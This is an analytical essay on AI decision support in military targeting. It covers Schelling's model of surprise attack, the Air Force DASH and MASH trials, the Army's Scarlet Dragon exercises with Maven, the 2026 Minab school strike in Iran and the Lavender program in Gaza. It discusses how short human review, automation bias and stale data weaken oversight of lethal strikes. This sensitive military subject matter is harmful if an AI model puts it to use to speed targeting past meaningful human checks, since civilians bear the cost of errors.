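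When the price of a product falls, demand grows for the things people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that, in the same way, good data and clear judgment become more valuable as AI makes predictions easier to produce. An army with more predictions has more decisions to make about what to look for and what to do with the answers. Enemies will also have more reason to corrupt its data and confuse its commanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring more complexity, delay and confusion instead of quick victories. The technology website OODA Loop quotes their conclusion that the overall effect of easier prediction on decision-making is "indeterminate".

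This argument and the one about bottlenecks both start from the fact that human judgment is the scarce part of the process when machines do everything else quickly. Goldfarb and Lindsay infer that armed forces need more of it, while the pessimists infer that commanders will ration it. Both could be right, because commanders can cut human review even when it is valuable. They see the time saved immediately, but a mistake the review would have caught may not come to light for weeks, if ever.

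Goldfarb and Lindsay also relied on a clear boundary between prediction and judgment, which newer software blurs. When a language model in Maven ranks targets by strategic importance, the ranking already includes a judgment about what matters. An officer can disagree with that judgment, but only after noticing it and working out which factors the model weighted too heavily. Officers may therefore need more time for judgment as the software gets better at producing finished recommendations.

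How people react to the software also matters. Johnson, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites research in which people deferred more to machines as tasks became more demanding and stressful and time grew shorter. If commanders do the same, a review could lose its value before anyone formally shortens it. People can also distrust the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compare West Point cadets with the general public and look for both premature distrust of algorithms and excessive trust in them. A commander who distrusts the software has a reason to keep the full ten minutes for review.

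### From errors to a "flash war"

Dropping human review increases errors only if reviewers were catching some. Suppose 2 percent of the strikes a system proposes are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those. Out of 100 proposals, one wrong strike goes ahead with review and two go ahead without it. If better software cut the error rate to 1 percent, the headquarters could drop the review and still make one wrong strike per 100 proposals.

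But a faster headquarters will probably process more than 100 proposals. If it processes 500 in the same period, the original software and reviewers would let through five wrong strikes, or ten without the reviewers. Faster command can therefore cause more accidental harm even if it is no less careful about each target.

Most such mistakes would not start a wider war, but Scharre worries that some would set off an automatic reaction on the other side, which would then set off another. The analogy is with the stock market, where programs trade within milliseconds. In 2010 such programs worsened a "flash crash" that caused about $1 trillion in market losses, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. In the military equivalent, a "flash war", automated forces would escalate faster than people could understand what was happening.

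After the crash, markets introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which stop trading when a price moves too sharply. Battlefields have no equivalent, according to a summary of Scharre's essay in Foreign Policy (2018). No authority can halt both armies. Each side could pause its own systems, but it would have to trust the enemy to do the same.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A trading program completes a sale the moment it decides on one, while ships, troops and most weapons take time to move. An exchange can also cancel a bad trade, so a flash crash does less permanent damage than a mistaken attack. Above all, a flash war requires machines on at least two sides that act without waiting for approval. If a decision-support system only recommends a response and a person must approve it, that person's pause interrupts the chain of automatic responses. The danger is that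 the pause could become too short to ask whether the enemy's last move was deliberate.

Another advantage of people, according to Scharre, is that they can understand what a vague instruction is for and apply it to events that nobody foresaw. For example, a government can tell a ship's captain to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. Scharre isn't sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, and would rather keep people in charge of anything that could escalate.

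### Schelling's burglar

Fear on one side can increase fear on the other even without machines. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might shoot, or because the other might expect him to.

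It seems obvious that these fears should feed on each other until somebody fires. Schelling tested this with a simple model of two countries. Peace is worth 1 to each of them. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. There is also a probability *p* that the other country will attack even though it shouldn't, because of an accident, a misjudgment or a leader who really wants war. Leaving aside a country's own chance of such an error, its choice is between:

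- attacking, which is worth (1 − *p*) × *h*;
- waiting, which is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h*.

Waiting is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, for example, a country can tolerate any risk below 50 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4.

Schelling found that fear does not build up gradually between two calculating players who both know these numbers. If the risk is below the limit for both, neither has a reason to attack, and each knows this about the other. If it is above the limit for either of them, both attack at once.

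The model still gives a reason to worry about speed, because the tolerable risk depends on how much a country gains by going first. If faster targeting raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, the tolerable risk would fall from 50 to 10 percent. The same 20 percent risk would then be a reason to attack instead of a reason to wait. Strategists use the term crisis stability for the safer condition, in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

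Schelling also found two ways fear can escalate. One is nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes, the burglar becomes more frightened and more likely to fire, which frightens the householder further. The other is a fallible warning system, which may mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse. With a given system, a country can miss fewer bombers only by accepting more false alarms. When it becomes more afraid, it demands less evidence before it responds. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then lowers its own standard of evidence.

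Both countries would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly, but Schelling noted that neither can see how long the other will wait to be sure. A promise to keep a ten-minute human review has the same weakness, because satellite images can show how many missiles an enemy has but not whether an officer reads the evidence before pressing a button.

Schelling's answer was to make waiting safe. In passages of *Arms and Influence* reproduced by the blog Isegoria (2026), he compares the nuclear age with 1914, when railways let armies reach the border within days and made any pause in mobilisation dangerous. A country whose forces can survive an attack can take a few minutes to check the first warning before acting, and a rival that knows this can safely wait too. Both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if neither gains much by acting first.

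A country can therefore sometimes escape the race without becoming faster, by dispersing, hiding or protecting its forces. AI could also help if it gave earlier warning or produced fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. But a live picture that makes an enemy's hidden forces easier to find has the opposite effect, because it gives the enemy less reason to think waiting is safe.

### Generals, lieutenants and machines

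A faster system may take decisions away from some people and give them to others, though the argument so far treats "people" as one group. A general who once received a written report at the end of the day can now watch a platoon on a screen. The writer P. W. Singer calls senior officers who use such a view to direct small units "tactical generals". Johnson points out that this is tempting because nobody understands the general's intentions better than the general. A senior officer may also know about political risks that a lieutenant does not, and can take personal responsibility for the result.

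Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, accept that a transparent battlefield can tempt leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They want to protect mission command, in which leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. In their design, detailed data flow up from the field, while only short statements of intent and selected information flow back down. But the detailed data also allow generals to interfere, so the design also depends on generals choosing not to.

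Commanders who need a fast decision have a reason to leave it to somebody closer to the fighting. If a request has to pass through three headquarters and each takes five minutes, approval takes 15 minutes, longer than the entire 12-minute process in the earlier example. Jamming also moves decisions to people lower in the chain of command, because a lieutenant who loses contact with headquarters must decide or do nothing. A drone that loses contact with its operator can abort its mission or continue without the operator, and the more drones the enemy jams, the greater the pressure to let them continue.

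Chinese theorists and outside analysts differ on how well AI suits a centralised army. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that PLA theorists expect cooperation with machines to improve the army's centralised decision-making immeasurably. An analyst quoted in *How AI is changing warfare*, a 2024 Economist article excerpted on CNAS's website, thinks the PLA's centralised decision-making might instead hinder AI decision support.

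Central control and delegation can grow together, partly because they apply to different decisions. A general may personally approve a strike on an enemy leader, or any strike near a border, while leaving hundreds of strikes on artillery to subordinates or software. A live view of the battlefield makes it easier for the general to control selected strikes, but the number of targets makes it hard to avoid delegating the rest.

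The general directs the lieutenant while communications work, but when the enemy jams them, the lieutenant suddenly has to act alone. Johnson warns that junior officers who have spent months following instructions from above will lack experience in making difficult decisions just when they need it.

Software allows a third combination, in which a single central choice settles many cases in advance. Suppose a headquarters decides that drones may attack any vehicle that a detector classifies as a launcher with at least 90 percent confidence. The senior officer who chose that threshold has more influence over the battle than most generals of the past, but no one looks at each vehicle before a drone attacks it. The captains and majors who used to examine individual cases no longer take part in the decision, because headquarters sets the rule and a machine applies it.

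Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why this arrangement is hard to run safely. When a system is complex, people close to a problem need the freedom to deal with surprises. When its parts react to one another quickly, somebody at the centre needs to coordinate the response before a failure spreads. A fast, highly connected command system needs both local freedom and central coordination, but giving more authority to one level tends to take it from the other.

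Boyd's own solution was to let levels of command work at different speeds. Small units would act quickly within a slower plan, and senior commanders would resist the urge to interfere. Farnell adds that delegation is safer when commanders and subordinates already agree on the problem and on which risks are acceptable. They have to reach that agreement before the battle, since a 12-minute process leaves little time to do so, and without it a lieutenant with a faster link and a better map may carry out the wrong plan sooner.

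## Military trials of AI planning and targeting tools

The headquarters that cut its process from 60 minutes to 12 was an invented example. Most published measurements of real staffs come from the United States. The Air Force spent much of 2025 comparing battle crews with AI tools in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and the Army has run targeting exercises with Maven since 2020. AI saved time in every trial that published a comparison, but it is harder to tell how much of that saving remains after people read and check the software's output.

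### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The Air Force divides command into 52 decisions, and each DASH trial in 2025 focused on one. Software teams spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building a tool for that decision, working beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets.

DASH-1, held in April 2025, tested tools for deciding which actions against something on the map are possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the tools. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software made about as many errors as people did. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the wing that takes part in the trials, so these are the Air Force's own claims. Because the unaided run came first, practice may also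 explain some of the improvement.

The task in DASH-2, in July, was to choose the best weapon for an already identified target. This is complicated because one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

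The wait for a set of options was therefore 120 times shorter, and Breaking Defense calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads the trials, put the gain at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A battle manager told the same reporter that the process took about ten minutes without the software. The published accounts do not explain why these numbers differ.

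Some of the AI plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people. Both descriptions can be true, since people also make unworkable plans, but the release gives no error rate for the people in DASH-2. It reports that 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

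Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would fail. The software also ranked its recommendations, so nobody would have to read them all. A commander would mainly want to know how often the top few options work, which the published results do not show.

### The 97 percent result in DASH-3

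DASH-3, in September 2025, required broader plans. Crews had to plan an air strike, move aircraft whose base was damaged, or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans counted as viable and tactically valid. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI tool scored 97 percent, and AI systems could produce a plan in under a minute.

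Ohlund described the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97 percent figure is for the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 percent figure covers all the human plans. The Air Force's release does not give scores for the other tools or for the best human crew.

The organisers also deliberately put the participants under stress, giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the scenario also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real command networks are classified, so the crews had to use unclassified imitations of the systems and data they knew.

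The scenario was new to both the people and the software, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. However, the company behind the winning tool had standardised the briefing's data, adjusted its spreadsheets and translated its written passages into a form the tool could use.

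Some of these conditions would also exist in a war. A real crisis would be unfamiliar and stressful, and software that stores the range of every missile would be valuable. But clean data would be harder to get. In DASH-2, the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and companies struggled to combine the different data sources.

Generating a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only 67 percent of the finished plans would be error-free. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use and that they were not a replacement for human planners.

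DASH-3 was also a weak test of whether developers had fixed the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI plans "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point, so people apparently still had to finish them.

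### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks from the earlier trials in a trial called MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. That is one team's experience after a week of practice. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was continuing, and he spoke only of "initial trends".

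When tools are linked, an early mistake can carry through to the final plan. If the first tool misjudges what a target is, the second may choose a weapon suited to the wrong kind of target. The MASH crews were well placed to notice such mistakes because the Air Force had asked them to look for faults in the software's reasoning and the developers sat directly behind them. Staff in a headquarters under attack would have neither that assignment nor developers nearby.

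### Scarlet Dragon

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and a Marine missile system hit it. Passing the target digitally took 743 minutes, and by 2024 it took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. These times measure how fast target data moves between units, not how long anyone spends deciding whether to strike.

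A 2021 test is better evidence of what people contribute, though its algorithms are now old. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan reports 44 percent precision for AI alone and about 85 percent for people alone. When the AI showed analysts where to look and they checked its findings, the result exceeded 95 percent. The work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

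Analysts using the software did better than either analysts or software alone, even though the software did badly on its own. The analysts evidently rejected many of its suggestions. Most of the saving came from their no longer having to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves, but this also gave them less chance of finding a target the software had missed. The article does not say whether the 95 percent figure accounts for such misses.

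In the best-known result from Scarlet Dragon, the corps showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with far fewer staff, according to Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Army Times reported this as 20 soldiers managing "the same workload".

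Probasco's wording is narrower and leaves the basis of the comparison unclear. The paper gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. The 20 people counted for Scarlet Dragon were members of the cell, whereas the 2,000 counted for Iraq may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, and at least 21 firms helped to develop the system. The Iraq cell faced a real enemy, while the exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that software can replace much clerical work, such as searching images and passing requests along, but weak evidence about the quality of decisions.

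Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing else and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Soldiers in the exercises sometimes overruled the software. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. This shows they had the authority to refuse, but they could use it only if they noticed a problem.

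### Why subtle errors are hard to find

The infrared weapon from DASH-2 shows why a flaw in a plan can be hard for a reviewer to spot. A plan could correctly list an aircraft within range, a weapon powerful enough to destroy the target, and a target that the commander has approved, but leave out the weather. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to know that the weapon homes in on heat and that cloud can hide the heat, and then think to check the weather report.

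A reviewer would have noticed at a glance if the software had assigned a tank to an air mission, because the mistake would be visible in the plan. Finding an omission takes longer, because the reviewer has to think through what could make the plan fail and check each possibility, which means redoing part of the planning. In one minute, most people can only judge whether a plan looks sensible, so they would miss a subtle error.

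The people who benefit most from an AI tool's suggestion may be the least able to check it. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH-2 had made him think of using satellites where he would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The tools often gave explanations for their rankings, which made the battle managers more confident, but if an explanation leaves out the weather, they won't learn from it that the weather matters.

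Better software could make the remaining errors harder to catch. At the success rate humans achieved in DASH-3, about half the plans would be faulty, so a reviewer would expect to find faults. At 97 percent, only one plan in 33 would be faulty, and long runs of good plans can encourage automation bias. The better tool would probably still let fewer bad plans through, but the reviewer would contribute less to that result.

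Language models often leave out necessary details when they analyse a military problem. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve invented planning documents and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for the ten scenarios, and the best model met 62 percent of them. Of the failures on points a good analysis should contain, about 60 percent were complete omissions and under 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, and the model wrote "willing regional partners", which was accurate but would not help a planner work out whose airfields were available.

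Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human staffs to write analyses, so the 62 percent does not show whether people would do better. The models also worked from a single prompt, without the custom software used in the DASH trials. The types of error are more informative than the score, because they suggest that a reviewer who checks only for false statements would miss most errors.

### What the trials timed and scored

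The largest gains in speed come from trials that timed only the software. Trials that also timed people's work found gains of five to seven times.

| Trial | What the time covers | Before | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, 2021 | AI search and analysts' checks | over 320 min | about 60 min | about 5 times |
| DASH-1, 2025 | Crew using the tools | not published | not published | 7 times |
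| DASH-2, 2025 | Software producing options | 16 min | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| DASH-3, 2025 | Software producing plans | 19 min | under 1 min | over 19 times |
| MASH, 2026 | Crew using the tools (one captain's account) | 1 tasking in 50–60 min | 5 or 6 taskings in that time | 5–6 times |

The tasks differ, so the three smaller figures may be similar partly by coincidence. But human work does limit the gain in speed. If an officer in DASH-2 spent five minutes checking the options, the process would be about three times faster than before instead of 120 times.

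The published results mostly cover speed, the number of options and their viability. Even the viability percentages are less objective than they seem, because the accounts of DASH do not explain what made a plan viable. Four trained planners graded 190 items from the MA-Bench analyses and split two against two on 26 of them.

The published figures do not show how long crews spent checking a plan or how often they rejected a bad one. Researchers collected data on workload in DASH-2, but the release gives no numbers. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day exercise with Maven that also aimed to reduce the "cognitive load" on people. A lighter load could leave a crew with more attention for checking, or it could mean the crew is checking less. Researchers could tell which by hiding ten flawed plans among 90 sound ones and counting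 how many of each the crew approved.

This matters more as people's role shrinks. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a person "on the loop" as someone who makes some final decisions after the computer has made, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations. That person may still be in the loop in the usual sense, but would choose only among options the software proposed.

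The results also do not show how the tools perform against an enemy who feeds them false information. Such an enemy would be relying on the tools to treat a planted report as certain. MA-Bench gives some indication of this risk, because its documents include unconfirmed and conflicting reports. When models listed the known facts, they made the mistake the experts had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as certain, in 44 percent of the cases where it was possible. Both the experts and the AI grader were less consistent in judging mistakes of this kind, so the figure is approximate.

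The Air Force has started to make its scenarios less clear-cut. In the July 2026 DASH, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The release includes no figures for speed or accuracy.

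## AI-assisted command in recent wars

The Air Force trials gave crews a few problems at a time, but when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with help from Maven. That figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

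Stanley said Maven had helped with these strikes, but did not say how many depended on it. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), attributes almost all of 13,500 strikes to Maven. It cites a Reuters story dated 20 March, more than two weeks before the 38-day campaign ended, so the story is a doubtful source for the whole period.

### How long a reviewer had for each target

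A thousand targets in a day sounds like too many for anyone to check. Whether it is depends on how many people were checking:

time per target = review teams × hours worked ÷ targets

One team working around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had 29 minutes per target, which is longer than the ten-minute review in the earlier headquarters example.

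The pace also fell after the first day. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Together, that count and the other two give a rough picture of the campaign.

| Period | Targets | Targets per day | Time per target, one team | Time per target, 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
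| Days 2–12 | 4,500 | 409 | 3.5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Days 13–38 | 7,500 | 288 | 5 minutes | 100 minutes |

The published accounts do not give the number of teams, so the strike rate alone cannot show that review was only a formality. Average review time can also be misleading, because a team might sensibly spend 30 seconds on an isolated radar and two hours on a building in a city, provided it can tell which targets need longer.

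Much of the checking may also have happened before the war. If staff had already vetted 900 of the first 1,000 targets, a single team could have spent 14 minutes on each of the other 100. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say the US military compiled its target list over decades and military lawyers scrutinised it. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

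Other reports suggest that a larger share of the work was done late. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions hundreds of locations that were reportedly added to the lists in the weeks before the attack. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are compatible if Claude was mainly ranking sites already on the list, but they would imply very different amounts of human checking if it was proposing new ones.

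Preparing targets early gives reviewers more time, but the information about the targets can go out of date, as happened with a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Bloomberg counted two missiles and at least 123 dead children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

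The Pentagon has not released its review, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. Bloomberg's September account draws on people involved in the review. Several websites repeated it under stronger headlines. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon "blames AI", and Developpez.com's *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* says that Palantir's AI was behind the strike. Both pages' summaries of the findings, however, list reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

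The school building had once been part of the military compound, and the main US database still listed the site as military. Bloomberg found that builders had apparently finished the dividing walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who chose targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives the same account. The US military had held the correct information for almost seven years, so the failure was partly one of data fusion, the task Maven is supposed to perform.

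There were other chances to catch the mistake. An early Pentagon inquiry found that Central Command had based the target's coordinates on old Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking them against current imagery, according to Ground News' *Initial Pentagon findings suggest ‘targeting mistake’ led to U.S. missile strike*. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, so an internet search might have been enough to identify it.

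CNN's sources say that senior commanders knew some of their information was stale. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, also citing CNN, adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

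If this is right, it is the most serious of the failures, because a warning system worked and people with the authority to stop overrode it. But it is unclear how specific the warnings were. For a commander, overriding an alert on one building is a different decision from waiving a general reminder that covers hundreds of old entries. If most of the list was old, a general reminder would not have shown which entry was a school.

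In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine that year. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and Bloomberg found that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

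That cut left less time to check each target. By the review-time formula, one official working alone and without sleep would have had 86 seconds for each of the first day's targets. Ten officials dividing the list would have had about 14 minutes for each target, enough to compare an old image with a new one. Nobody can know whether a larger team would have picked out this building, but mapping schools near military sites was one of the team's main tasks.

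Bloomberg reported that Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Such reliance on the software would be a case of automation bias.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven was never meant to find stale records, it did not malfunction, and the error was in what its users believed about it. But a supplier and a headquarters share some responsibility for teaching users what a tool doesn't check.

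Albergotti's sources go further, calling the strike a human error that AI would have been unlikely to make. They say the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a fixed compound such as Minab's would have come from the older, human-made list. Software that compares satellite images might have detected the new walls. Just Security also noted in March that officials considered an AI error unlikely. Both accounts came six months before Bloomberg's. They give good reason to doubt that a model selected the school by itself, but they do not show whether confidence in Maven led people to check less.

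CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. In one, commanders ignored warnings from software, while in the other, staff waited for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in an intelligence database but did not carry over into Maven, or if commanders saw them but their staff did not. The difference matters for preventing another such strike, because better software would help staff who never received a warning but would do little to stop a commander who had decided to go ahead regardless.

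### A human decision under a chosen deadline

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. None of the leaked findings contradict this, so in the usual terminology a human was in the loop at Minab.

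The approval was weak by the stricter test of effective control. The commanders had the authority to reject the target, but they lacked the 2019 note, and some of their staff misunderstood what the software would catch. They also had little time, although the target did not require a quick decision, since a building, unlike a launcher, cannot be moved. Waiting a day to check it might have made the attack less of a surprise, since people and equipment could have left the base next door, but the United States had chosen the date of the attack and the size of the first day's list.

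In September an independent fact-finding mission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

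Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding that the US acted "wilfully", with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission accused US forces of aiming at the building without properly checking what it was, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely explanation, and did not conclude that anyone knew children were inside.

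Some American politicians called the Minab school strike a mistake, but an unintended strike can still be unlawful. Lawfare explains that forces can violate humanitarian law by failing to take necessary precautions, such as keeping no-strike lists up to date. Amnesty International, in Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*, says forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Comparing two satellite images would seem feasible, and the building had looked like a school since at least 2018.

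The mission had no access to the Pentagon's review, and its report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department accused the Human Rights Council of anti-American bias. In the Associated Press's account, neither response addressed the evidence about the building.

### Central Command adds more AI checking

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying another Bloomberg report, describes software that reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

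These changes address some of what went wrong. A program that compared the 2018 image with the database entry, or searched for the compound's name, could plausibly have caught the error in seconds, and could do the same for 1,000 other targets. The public information is especially valuable because it doesn't come from the database being checked.

But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who learns that a building is now a clinic must get the official record changed, and a process for doing that failed in 2019. Officials say Maven does not remove targets by itself, so a person must act on each flag. If CNN's sources are right, the hardest part of the problem is that commanders in a hurry see a flag and proceed anyway.

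Too many false alarms would make this more likely. Suppose 10 targets out of 1,000 are really civilian buildings, and a checking program flags 9 of them along with 20 percent of the other 990. Staff would face 207 flags, 198 of them false. Spending 30 minutes on each would take more than 100 hours. A headquarters that wanted to strike the whole list within a day would need about five teams to review the flags, or it would have to ignore some. No published figures show how often the new checks raise false alarms or miss real errors.

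The Pentagon has also been slow to learn from the strike. It finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which determine whether a weapon hit and damaged the intended target, within a week. In the third stage, analysts would normally examine all the relevant intelligence, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered it by early July. Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers who were still planning strikes. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took a long time because the failures went back years.

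Without such reviews, nobody can calculate the campaign's error rate. If one target in 1,000 was wrong, the 13,000 strikes would include 13 mistakes, or 130 if the rate was one in 100. The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children beside an obvious landmark, and mistakes at empty or isolated buildings would attract less attention.

### Gaza and the 20-second review

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a program, also called Lavender, that scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer who reviewed targets recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a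 man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes per name, the review would take more than 12,000 hours. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the program right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking each person's sex would identify only the women among them.

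The Israeli army disputed this account. It told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

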